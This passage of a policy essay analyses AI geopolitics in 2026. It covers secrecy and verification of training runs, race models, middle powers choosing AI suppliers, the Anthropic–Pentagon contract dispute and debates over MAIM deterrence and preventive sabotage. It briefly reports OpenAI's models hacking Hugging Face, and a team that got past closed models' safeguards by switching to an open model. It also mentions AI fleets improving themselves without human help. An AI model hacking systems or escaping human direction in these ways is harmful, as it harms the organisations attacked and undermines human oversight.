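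Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project should be easier to monitor, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and nobody's economy would depend on it yet. A government could also train the system on computers separate from those its military uses, so that inspectors would learn little about the military ones. They expect a race to be so dangerous that countries would accept some exposure, and some uncertainty, to avoid one.

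Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is less hopeful about keeping the secrets apart. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare every large training run in advance. A cluster under inspection may also be serving commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Records of its chips and network traffic could show how fast the country can mobilise computing power and where the bottlenecks are. AI makes such inferences easier, and a government that hands over records today must also worry about what a future system could extract from them.

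Daley's objection is stronger for today's industry, where the leading developers are companies that run many services on shared hardware. Katzke and Futerman's argument would fit a separate state project better, and they admit that it weakens if developers can spread training across many sites or need much less computing power. The later discussion of commitments by states covers methods that might prove compliance while revealing very little.

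### How rivals judge what they cannot see

A refusal to show something is evidence of guilt, but how strong it is depends on how likely an innocent country would be to refuse. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a secret programme, and that a guilty rival would certainly turn inspectors away. If it thinks an innocent rival would do so half the time, a refusal raises the chance of guilt to 33 per cent, but if it thinks an innocent rival would do so only one time in ten, the chance rises to 71 per cent. Most American officials made roughly the second judgment about Iraq, because they didn't appreciate how much Saddam feared for his own safety.

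Daley describes how fear of spying can feed on itself. The fear leads a country to restrict what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspecting.

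Doubt about a rival's progress also makes people work faster. Einstein, who had warned Roosevelt about a German atomic bomb, said in 1947 that had he known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a similar problem among companies. When the risk of disaster is high, firms would stop if and only if their rivals did, but if they can't observe one another well, they end up in a war of attrition instead.

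Historians of the atomic bomb have found other harms from secrecy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One argues that excessive secrecy helped defeat the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Another concludes from the Manhattan Project's leaks that secrecy may not give a lab enough of a lead over its rivals to do safety work at the end of development. Rendall and colleagues add that secrecy would make it harder for the public to debate the risks.

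### When openness makes a race worse

The main argument for secrecy about capabilities is Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. But in their model the team with the best score always wins, so luck plays no part.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck back to the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. A number they call decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves a team's chance of winning. A team that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 98 per cent when it is 20. They find that making capabilities public is safer than letting each team know only its own, unless decisiveness is high. Teams that learn they are far apart take fewer risks, and this usually outweighs the extra risks taken by teams that learn they are close.

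The case for hiding capabilities is strongest in the situation that worries people most, a close race in which a small lead decides the outcome. Openness is better if progress depends heavily on luck. Enmity is a fixed input in both models, but secrecy could increase it by making a rival's intentions harder to judge.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) writes that openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good for people now and in the long run. But he thinks openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race closer just as advanced AI arrives, so close that no developer could win while using a safety method that causes any delay.

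This suggests that a lab or government that wants to be trusted should publish what it intends to do with powerful AI and how it keeps its systems safe, while protecting the details of how to build them. But goals are easy to misstate. A rival who wants proof will ask to see the code, the computers and the models, which raises Coe and Vaynman's trade-off again.

### Secrets and disclosures in 2026

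Companies would keep secrets for commercial reasons even if nobody expected AI to become decisive. One way to separate the two motives is to ask whether a company would still hide something if the worst a competitor could do with it was win customers.

Most secrecy about unreleased models looks ordinary by that test. In September 2026, OpenAI used an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to The Next Web. A company may hold such a model back because it is expensive to run or still needs testing, and nothing shows that OpenAI was hiding it from a future enemy. Either way, anyone who had judged OpenAI by its products would have underestimated it.

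Anthropic, by contrast, did act on an expected use when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, because criminals or hostile states could have used the model to break into computers. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that the unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software, and it started Project Glasswing to help defenders repair them. It made the model's ability public but kept the details of unrepaired flaws private, much as Holmes recommends for weapons. Helping to repair the flaws also meant giving up means of attack that an aggressor would have kept, though Anthropic still had the model that could find more.

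Commercial motives may also have played a part. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its power, and *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines what happens when a competitor hears such a warning.

In Ding's model, a lab finds proof that its AI is dangerous and decides whether to warn the world. Suppose that 60 per cent of labs with such proof are well advanced, and that a rival gains from speeding up only if the lab it faces is at least 50 per cent likely to be advanced. The lab gains 3.5 from giving a warning and loses anything from 0 to 10 in preparing it. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses a further 3 and a less advanced one a further 1. By Ding's formulas, the rival then speeds up after half of all warnings. Advanced labs, which have the most to disclose, report 20 per cent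 of their dangerous findings, while the others report 30 per cent.

Paying labs to report doesn't solve this problem. If a subsidy raises the value of a warning from 3.5 to 4.9, advanced labs report 28 per cent of their findings and other labs report 42 per cent, but the rival now speeds up after 70 per cent of warnings. But Ding finds that if a lab's only reward for issuing a warning is a safer world, its warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident, even if the rival speeds up. He also acknowledges that it's impossible to tell from public records whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

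Distillation gives labs another reason to keep their best models private, since competitors can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported. Any company would want to stop competitors from copying its product cheaply, so commercial interest alone could explain the labs' precautions. The security agencies' involvement suggests that Washington also fears what China could do with the copies.

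The Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute about an older kind of secrecy, between researchers who want credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and they had unpublished results by mid-August. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*, Buckmaster heard on 3 September that OpenAI had learned of their progress and taken up the same method. "Almost nobody else I know of was working on it," he wrote. Scientific American reported his allegation that OpenAI sent its model the decisive prompt only after the company had heard about the work.

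OpenAI says it "did not see any of their work". Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes a post on X in which Altman admitted that the effort began after rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem: "We were curious if ours could do it too." Buckmaster had entered drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The Rundown AI noted that the company denied accessing any specific user's data but left open whether anonymised data had improved its models.

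The method was already known. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By its own account, OpenAI learned from the rumours that a competitor's AI might have succeeded, and started work the same day. Nobody involved was worried about conquest, but a lab that reacts this fast to a rumour about mathematics would presumably react at least as fast to one about decisive AI. Researchers who use a competitor's tools also now have a reason to keep their drafts out of those tools.

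## How states and companies choose allies

Governments and companies have to decide whom to work with, even though secrecy leaves them guessing about one another. A small country must choose whose AI its banks and army will depend on, and an AI company must decide what it will let its own government do with its models. These choices depend partly on how they expect a partner to use powerful AI. Price, access to chips and past disputes also matter, and for smaller states they probably matter more.

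### Threats, fears and limits

Holmes, whose work on revealing military strength came up earlier, expects countries to side with the likely winner. The political scientist Stephen Walt reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He studied 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states usually *balance*, meaning they join forces against the state that threatens them most. They seldom *bandwagon*, or side with that state.

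Walt argues that states judge how threatening another state is by its total resources, its distance, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. This explains why most industrial countries sided with the United States in the Cold War, even though the United States was richer than the Soviet Union. The Soviet army was much closer to Western Europe, and Soviet leaders seemed more likely to use it. By the same reasoning, a country that leads in AI can keep its partners if they expect it to show restraint, but will drive them towards its rival if they expect it to attempt conquest.

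Walt thought weak states were more likely to bandwagon, or side with the power that threatens them, when nobody could protect them. If one country gained a decisive strategic advantage, almost every other country would be in that position, so a country that fears the leader has reason to oppose it early and give in later.

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Glenn Snyder, 1984) describes two fears that come with an alliance: *abandonment*, in which an ally fails to help, and *entrapment*, in which an ally drags its partner into a conflict the partner doesn't want. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other, because an ally that is sure of support can take more risks. The Netherlands, home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, has restricted exports to China under American pressure. This keeps American goodwill, but ASML loses sales and the country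 is drawn further into the rivalry between the United States and China.

A powerful state can ease both fears by accepting limits on itself. In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry argued that the winner of a major war can dominate the others, withdraw, or build an order that they will accept. The third choice requires institutions that give weaker states a say and make the winner's behaviour more predictable. After 1945 the United States tied itself to Western Europe through NATO and to shared rules on trade and money. Its partners became less afraid that it would bully or desert them, and the United States gained an order that was cheaper to run than an empire.

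These limits were never tight. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval and over the objections of France and Germany. Ikenberry's theory is also weaker when applied to decisive AI. In his theory, the winning state accepts limits partly because it expects its lead to fade and wants rules that will still favour it afterwards. A government that expected AI to keep it ahead for good would have much less reason to accept them. Its partners should therefore ask for limits while it still needs their factories and money.

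### A coalition of democracies

The best-known plan for an AI alliance is the "entente strategy" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. A group of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, build it quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from adversaries. The group would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with any country that supported its strategy to promote democracy. As more countries joined, adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain. Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

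He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. That history is less encouraging than he suggests. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. A coalition that shares powerful AI could likewise strengthen countries it later has reason to fear.

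Amodei's later essays pay more attention to what democracies themselves might do. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that they should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and worried that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He still opposed selling chips to China, and he wanted democratic intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from the inside.

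By June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described a coalition whose members would share chips with one another, deny them to outsiders and defend each other. Members would have to renounce AI-powered repression but would keep full authority over their own affairs. Less democratic countries could join once they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would. The News International's *Anthropic CEO calls for slower AI progress to bolster safety* (2026) reported that in September he called for AI development to slow down. Later that month he told the UN Security Council that no nation could manage AI alone. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that Amodei suggested starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

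Amodei has broadened his terms of entry and tightened his limits on members, but the coalition in his June plan still aims to stay ahead of its rivals and deny them chips. Critics object to that aim. The physicist Max Tegmark called the entente fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, and reported that others privately refer to it as "crush China". The magazine Current Affairs objected that Amodei ignores the security dilemma and that his hostility towards China makes the conflict he fears more likely. The Decoder, a technology news site, saw Cold War logic in the June version.

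The 2024 essay gives this objection considerable support. Amodei wanted democracies to use superior AI to get information and AI services past autocratic censors, and imagined an AI in everyone's pocket that would help dissidents bring down repressive governments. People living under such governments might welcome this, but the Chinese Communist Party would see it as a plan to overthrow the party, not as a sign of restraint.

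The bargain offered to adversaries also has a commitment problem. China would have to stop competing first and then rely on the coalition to keep sharing. If the coalition changed its mind ten years later, China would have no AI of its own to fall back on. Ikenberry's remedy would be an institution that gave China a real say over the leader's conduct. Amodei's June plan rests on coordination among sovereign states and includes no body that could overrule the United States, so even its allies would partly have to trust it to behave well.

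Amodei would reply that the alternative is worse. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he argues that only comparably powerful AI can counter drones, cyberattacks and propaganda backed by powerful AI, so a country without it couldn't defend itself against an autocracy that had it. Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's work on national security policy, similarly told the US Senate that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" of critical technologies and isn't looking for coexistence (Chhabra 2025). If he is right, Beijing would race whatever Americans published, and the entente would provoke little that wouldn't have happened anyway. But the evidence on China's aims, discussed earlier, doesn't establish that he is right.

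People have less reason to hope for or fear an AI coalition if AI can't overturn nuclear deterrence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection for RAND by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that even a state with huge economic and military advantages from AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that leaders' beliefs about AI affect stability whether or not they are true, so a coalition that announced it was seeking superiority could alarm China even if it couldn't achieve it.

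Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that make military AI easy to tell from civilian AI. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets. Rival states would also have a reason to join, since each could see more clearly what the other's armed forces were doing. A cartel that included China would threaten it less than an entente would, but smaller countries would have even less say.

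No government has adopted Amodei's whole plan. American export controls on chips resemble part of it, and fear of what China would do with AI helps explain them. But the United States has long kept military technology from its rivals, and it was allied with Japan and most of Western Europe long before AI was a concern. Anthropic also benefits commercially when Chinese competitors are short of chips. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which makes a coalition unlikely if its rules must also bind the United States as its leader.

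### Smaller states and the fear of being cut off

Most countries can't build leading AI systems and have to get them from others. A guest on 80,000 Hours said that a middle power most needs "sufficiently good access to sufficiently good AI", and that it can offer American labs financing, data and partnerships with established industries in return. A country that rents models from abroad has to consider whether the supplier's government might one day withhold them to get its way in a dispute.

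Suppose American models are worth 10 a year to a country, and losing them suddenly would cost it 20. Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are worth 8, and nobody can take them back once the country has them. A third option is to rent American models and spend 0.5 a year on a domestic programme that would halve the damage from a cut-off. With these invented numbers, the best choice depends on how likely the country thinks a cut-off is:

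| Yearly chance of a cut-off | American models only | American models and a domestic backup | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **9.6** | 9.3 | 8 |
| 10% | 8 | **8.5** | 8 |
| 20% | 6 | 7.5 | **8** |

Doubts about the supplier matter more when the rival products are close in quality. If the Chinese models were worth only 5, relying on American models alone would be better as long as the chance of a cut-off was below 25 per cent. If they were worth 9.5, the limit would be 2.5 per cent. In a small-scale version of Ikenberry's bargain, a country that puts the risk at 20 per cent would also return to American models if Washington made a promise believable enough to lower that estimate to 2 per cent. The models would not have to get better or cheaper.

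Domestic AI programmes make most sense as a backup. In 2024 India's government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for its national AI programme, a small fraction of the $53 billion that Alibaba alone has announced. In 2025 Swiss public institutions released an open model called Apertus. It was far weaker than the best commercial models, but Switzerland fully controls it. Such programmes give a country trained engineers, computers and a model it can run in an emergency. They don't make the country independent, because they mostly use chips from the American company Nvidia, as Switzerland did to train Apertus.

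Open models also have drawbacks. A country still needs chips to run them, the developer may keep its next version private, and a model could contain hidden flaws. But control over a model can be decisive in a crisis. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told the Security Council what happened when OpenAI's models hacked his company in the summer of 2026. According to Roytburg, Delangue's team tried to defend the company with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model. It chose that model because it worked, not because of any opinion about Beijing's intentions.

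China has built a diplomatic organisation around this demand. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters there. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts twelve Asian and ten African founders, and the others include Russia, Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Serbia and Belarus. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia.

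Pakistan has explained its worries most fully. At the Security Council in September 2026, its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, supported human control over AI and measures to prevent an arms race, but warned that efforts to slow frontier AI could become "a new form of gatekeeping". If a few countries set the pace and restricted everyone else, he said, a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion. According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he added that decisions about risks that everyone bears "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". Roytburg took the warning as a thinly veiled attack on American chip controls, or on rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones.

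Dar's argument was reasonable, whatever his government's motives. Denying chips to countries outside the coalition slows dangerous development but also keeps those countries weak, and they can't easily tell which effect the coalition wanted. Amodei's June plan would deliberately make being outside the coalition less and less attractive. Poorer countries could more easily trust a safety agreement that guaranteed them access to AI.

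Joining WAICO only partly explains Pakistan's position, because a year earlier its defence minister had told the Council that AI must not become a tool of "coercion, or technological monopoly" (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI*, 2025). The position also reflects Pakistan's ties to China, which supplied about four fifths of its imported weapons between 2020 and 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Pakistan would probably have joined a Chinese-led organisation on almost any subject.

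The same is true of several other founders. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela had been under American sanctions for years. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* links WAICO's creation to tighter American controls on chips and model weights, which suggests that access matters a good deal to the remaining founders. Brazil and Indonesia have elected governments and trade heavily with both powers. Membership seems to let them keep a second supplier available while giving up little, since a member can presumably still buy American models.

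Laos, Kazakhstan and Pakistan all border China, and all joined its organisation. Walt's theory suggests that China's neighbours would avoid it if countries were choosing sides mainly out of fear that the winner would conquer them. The three may trust Beijing, depend on it too much to refuse, or not expect AI to bring conquest. Their diplomacy instead shows a fear of being denied the technology. That fear is also an expectation about how the leader will use its lead, but it is much milder than the fear of losing a war.

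### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US government fell out over future uses of AI. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept the term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. These dates come from the court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

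The Pentagon wanted this freedom even for the most sensitive military and intelligence work, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic said that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

Anthropic and the Pentagon each had one of the two fears Snyder described. Anthropic feared entrapment, where its models might end up doing things it had promised to prevent, while the Pentagon feared abandonment by a supplier in the middle of an operation. Neither could have reduced its own fear without adding to the other's, since any veto that protected Anthropic's principles would also make its models less dependable in a war.

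On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Trump also banned Anthropic across the government, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions:

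| | District court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **First ruling** | 26 March: temporarily blocked the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| **Main ruling** | August: struck it down as unlawful retaliation | 25 September: upheld it by two votes to one |
| **Result** | Also blocked Trump's ban and the order to contractors | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems |

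In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic mainly for criticising the government's views. The appeals court majority in Washington rejected the claim of retaliation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

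The dispute is still open. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. On 20 November Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

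OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported. Google later signed a classified contract without the restrictions Alex Turner had proposed, which were nearly the same as Anthropic's. Many employees in the industry evidently shared Anthropic's concerns, but their employers took the work. The Pentagon had little reason to compromise because it had other suppliers, and a company that wants to limit how its AI is used has much less leverage if its competitors don't insist on the same limits.

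Expected use explains more of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon than of WAICO's membership. Anthropic gave up government business over two specific uses, and price and chips played no visible part. Amodei described his worries about surveillance and drone armies in January, before Hegseth's ultimatum, so he didn't invent them for the lawsuit. A reputation for safety also helps Anthropic attract customers and staff, but the company couldn't have known that this would make up for losing the Pentagon's business.

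Worry about unreliable software doesn't explain why the Pentagon went so far, because it could have just stopped buying the software. Instead it forbade every military contractor to deal with Anthropic, which looks more like punishment, as Lin concluded. Trump and Hegseth also publicly attacked the company's supposed ideology. The Pentagon probably did fear a model that would refuse orders in wartime, but ordinary politics seems to have determined much of the penalty.

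The dispute also weakens the case for the coalition that Amodei wants. Under his proposal, members would adopt safeguards against AI-powered surveillance and repression at home. The United States, which would lead the coalition, has blacklisted an American company for insisting on such a safeguard, so prospective members have some reason to doubt that it would accept limits from anyone else.

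## When fear of a rival's AI could lead to an attack

A country that distrusts the leader in AI can build a backup, rent models from someone else or join a rival bloc. If it expects the leader to overpower it anyway, it may consider force. A *preventive attack* is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger and is made before the rival threatens to strike. In Powell's model, war becomes attractive when a large and sudden shift in power is coming. Nobody knows whether AI will cause such a shift, so a government's decision depends on how likely it thinks one is.

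### When an attack would pay

Patell and Guest derive a simple condition. A country that attacks pays a cost *c* and removes the danger. A country that waits loses *V* if the leader later overpowers it, and otherwise loses nothing. If *p* is the chance of being overpowered, waiting costs *pV* on average, so an attack pays only if *pV* is greater than *c*, or:

*p* > *c*/*V*

If the loss from fighting would be 10 and the loss from being overpowered would be 50, the threshold is 20 per cent. These numbers and those in the examples below are invented.

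Patell and Guest apply the condition to one danger, that a leader who is restrained today will have turned aggressive by the time it has a decisive advantage. It also works for the three beliefs into which they divide a rival's fear. Each belief has to assume that the one before it is true, and multiplying them gives *p*:

| What the rival believes | At first | After some reassurance |
|---|---|---|
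| A decisive advantage is possible | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| If so, the leader will get one | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| If it gets one, it will use it against us | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Chance of being overpowered | 25% | 18% |
| Better choice | Attack | Wait |

After the reassurance, the rival still puts the chance that the leader would abuse a decisive advantage at 0.5, but it no longer gains by attacking. Partial reassurance is enough because the rival is also unsure of the first two beliefs. If it were certain of both, the leader would have to bring the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse below 0.2.

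A rival might also become less confident in the third belief even without a promise. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States might decide overthrowing the Chinese government is not worth it, even with a decisive advantage. A confrontation would draw resources away from very fast economic growth and end the gains from trade, and any surviving Chinese warheads would put American cities at risk.

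The calculation leaves out a lot. It assumes that an attack always works and that the attacker knows the cost in advance. It offers only a single choice between war and waiting, although a real government could wait a year and look again, or try something milder. It also ignores the chance that a failed attack would turn a restrained leader into a vengeful one. Some of this is easy to add. If the attack works with probability *s*, it pays only when *p* is above *c*/(*sV*):

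| Option | Cost | Chance of working | Pays if the chance of being overpowered is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open attack, as in the example | 10 | 100% | 20% |
| The same attack, but less reliable | 10 | 50% | 40% |
| The same attack, with a 10% risk of a nuclear war that costs another 100 | 20 | 100% | 40% |
| The same attack, when the two countries are already at war | 3 | 100% | 6% |
| Covert sabotage | 1 | 20% | 10% |

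The reassured rival, at 18 per cent, wouldn't start a war but would still gain from covert sabotage. To prevent sabotage too, the leader would have to bring the third belief below about 0.28.

The row for countries already at war is the most worrying. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Once the two countries were fighting over Taiwan, each would have much less to lose by attacking the other's AI projects.

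### A plan to deter bids for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to reason roughly like this, and they want to use that reasoning to promote stability. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival's superintelligence would endanger other countries whether or not the rival kept control of it, so other states would disable the project before it succeeded, by means ranging from covert sabotage to physical attack. If every state expects this, the paper argues, none will dare to try for dominance. It calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

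A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts first, to stop a rival's project from finishing. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It adds that the threat can work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will threaten each other's AI projects whatever anyone advises, and recommends making those threats more orderly. Governments would discuss which activities they could not tolerate and agree on escalating responses, starting with mild ones. They would build data centres far from cities, avoid making them too hard to attack, and eventually let inspectors in. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states had a more stable arrangement.

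### Can a rival tell when to act?

AI becomes more capable gradually, whereas a missile launch is a definite event. Delaney notes that the leader could add computing power and enlarge its training runs so slowly that its rival would never have an obvious moment to intervene.

Hendrycks and Khoja do propose a red line, which they call an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. Labs will probably approach this line gradually too, since AI coding agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering. A recursion might also be too quick to stop. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, compares the plan to Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a moratorium backed by a willingness to bomb rogue data centres. That proposal depended on noticing dangerous progress in time to stop it, and Abecassis thinks a recursion could take only days or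 weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say months or years, and that states could draw an earlier line if necessary.

They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have hinted that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying exactly what would trigger this, and nobody has taken down the country's power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, so the uncertainty is about how the United States would respond. With AI, a government may not know whether its rival has done anything at all.

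AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, focuses on this difficulty. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less computing power than comparable American ones, and senior American officials said it surprised them. At least a dozen American labs were working on advanced models when Arnold wrote, many of them at several sites. A country that feared sabotage would also have reason to spread false information about its progress. A spy who can see how close a project is to superintelligence can probably steal some of its methods, so each side would treat the other's monitoring as theft.

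Arnold worries that the United States might wrongly attack when it sees China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or might miss a new design that puts China far ahead. Suppose that one rival project in twenty is about to produce an AI that its owner would use for conquest. Spies raise the alarm about nine out of ten dangerous projects and one out of ten harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance that the project is dangerous is 32 per cent. A government willing to attack when that chance is above 20 per cent would do so, even though about two in three alarms are false.

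Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes war more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than their plan. They have a point, since a government that had never heard of MAIM would face the same false alarms. Their plan would reduce false alarms if it persuaded states to accept inspections, but if it only persuaded them to prepare sabotage, more governments would be ready to act on a false alarm.

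### Would the threat work?

In their critique *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that threatening to attack a rival's AI project would deter anyone. At worst, a country that ignores the threat loses its project, which it would also lose by giving in. Suppose success is worth 10, giving up is worth 0, and rivals would stop the project four times in five. Carrying on is then worth 2 on average, minus 0.8 times any further damage the attack does, so it is better than giving up if that damage is below 2.5. A milder attack may be less likely to start a war, but the threat of one is also a weaker deterrent.

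Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the plan would be useful even against a country determined to go on. The country would have to spend some of its money on protection instead of research, and it might choose safer methods than a recursion to avoid provoking anyone. If it rejected every approach, its rivals would also know more about its intentions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly expect deterrence to slow AI down without stopping it for good.

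The RAND critics worry more about escalation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats their judgment that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues expected each country to study the other's research with near-paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also objected that threatening to sabotage another country's AI is coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercive act is trying to dominate the world, and that resisting it is self-defence. They expect public opinion to adapt, as it did to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

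Even if self-defence justified such an attack, a government that had sincerely meant to show restraint would see it as an unprovoked attack on its most valuable industry. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

So it matters whether developers can hide or protect their work. At present the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, and security at most labs is lax. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects become able to withstand hacking and other sabotage, rivals will be left with only the threat of missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They would take a country's insistence on doing so as showing belligerent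 intentions.

That inference is risky because a lab has good reasons to keep out thieves, terrorists and criminals, and the same defences would also hinder a foreign government. American officials wrongly drew a similar conclusion from Saddam Hussein's secrecy. Weak security is also dangerous, because a rival that can sabotage a model can probably copy it.

### How likely is an attack?

Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme of the debate over how likely a preventive war is, and a group at RAND led by Zachary Burdette at the other. Delaney is somewhere in between. Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, he breaks the prediction in *Superintelligence Strategy* into three premises and gives his own odds for each, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

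| Premise | Delaney's odds | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research | Nuclear deterrence would probably survive |
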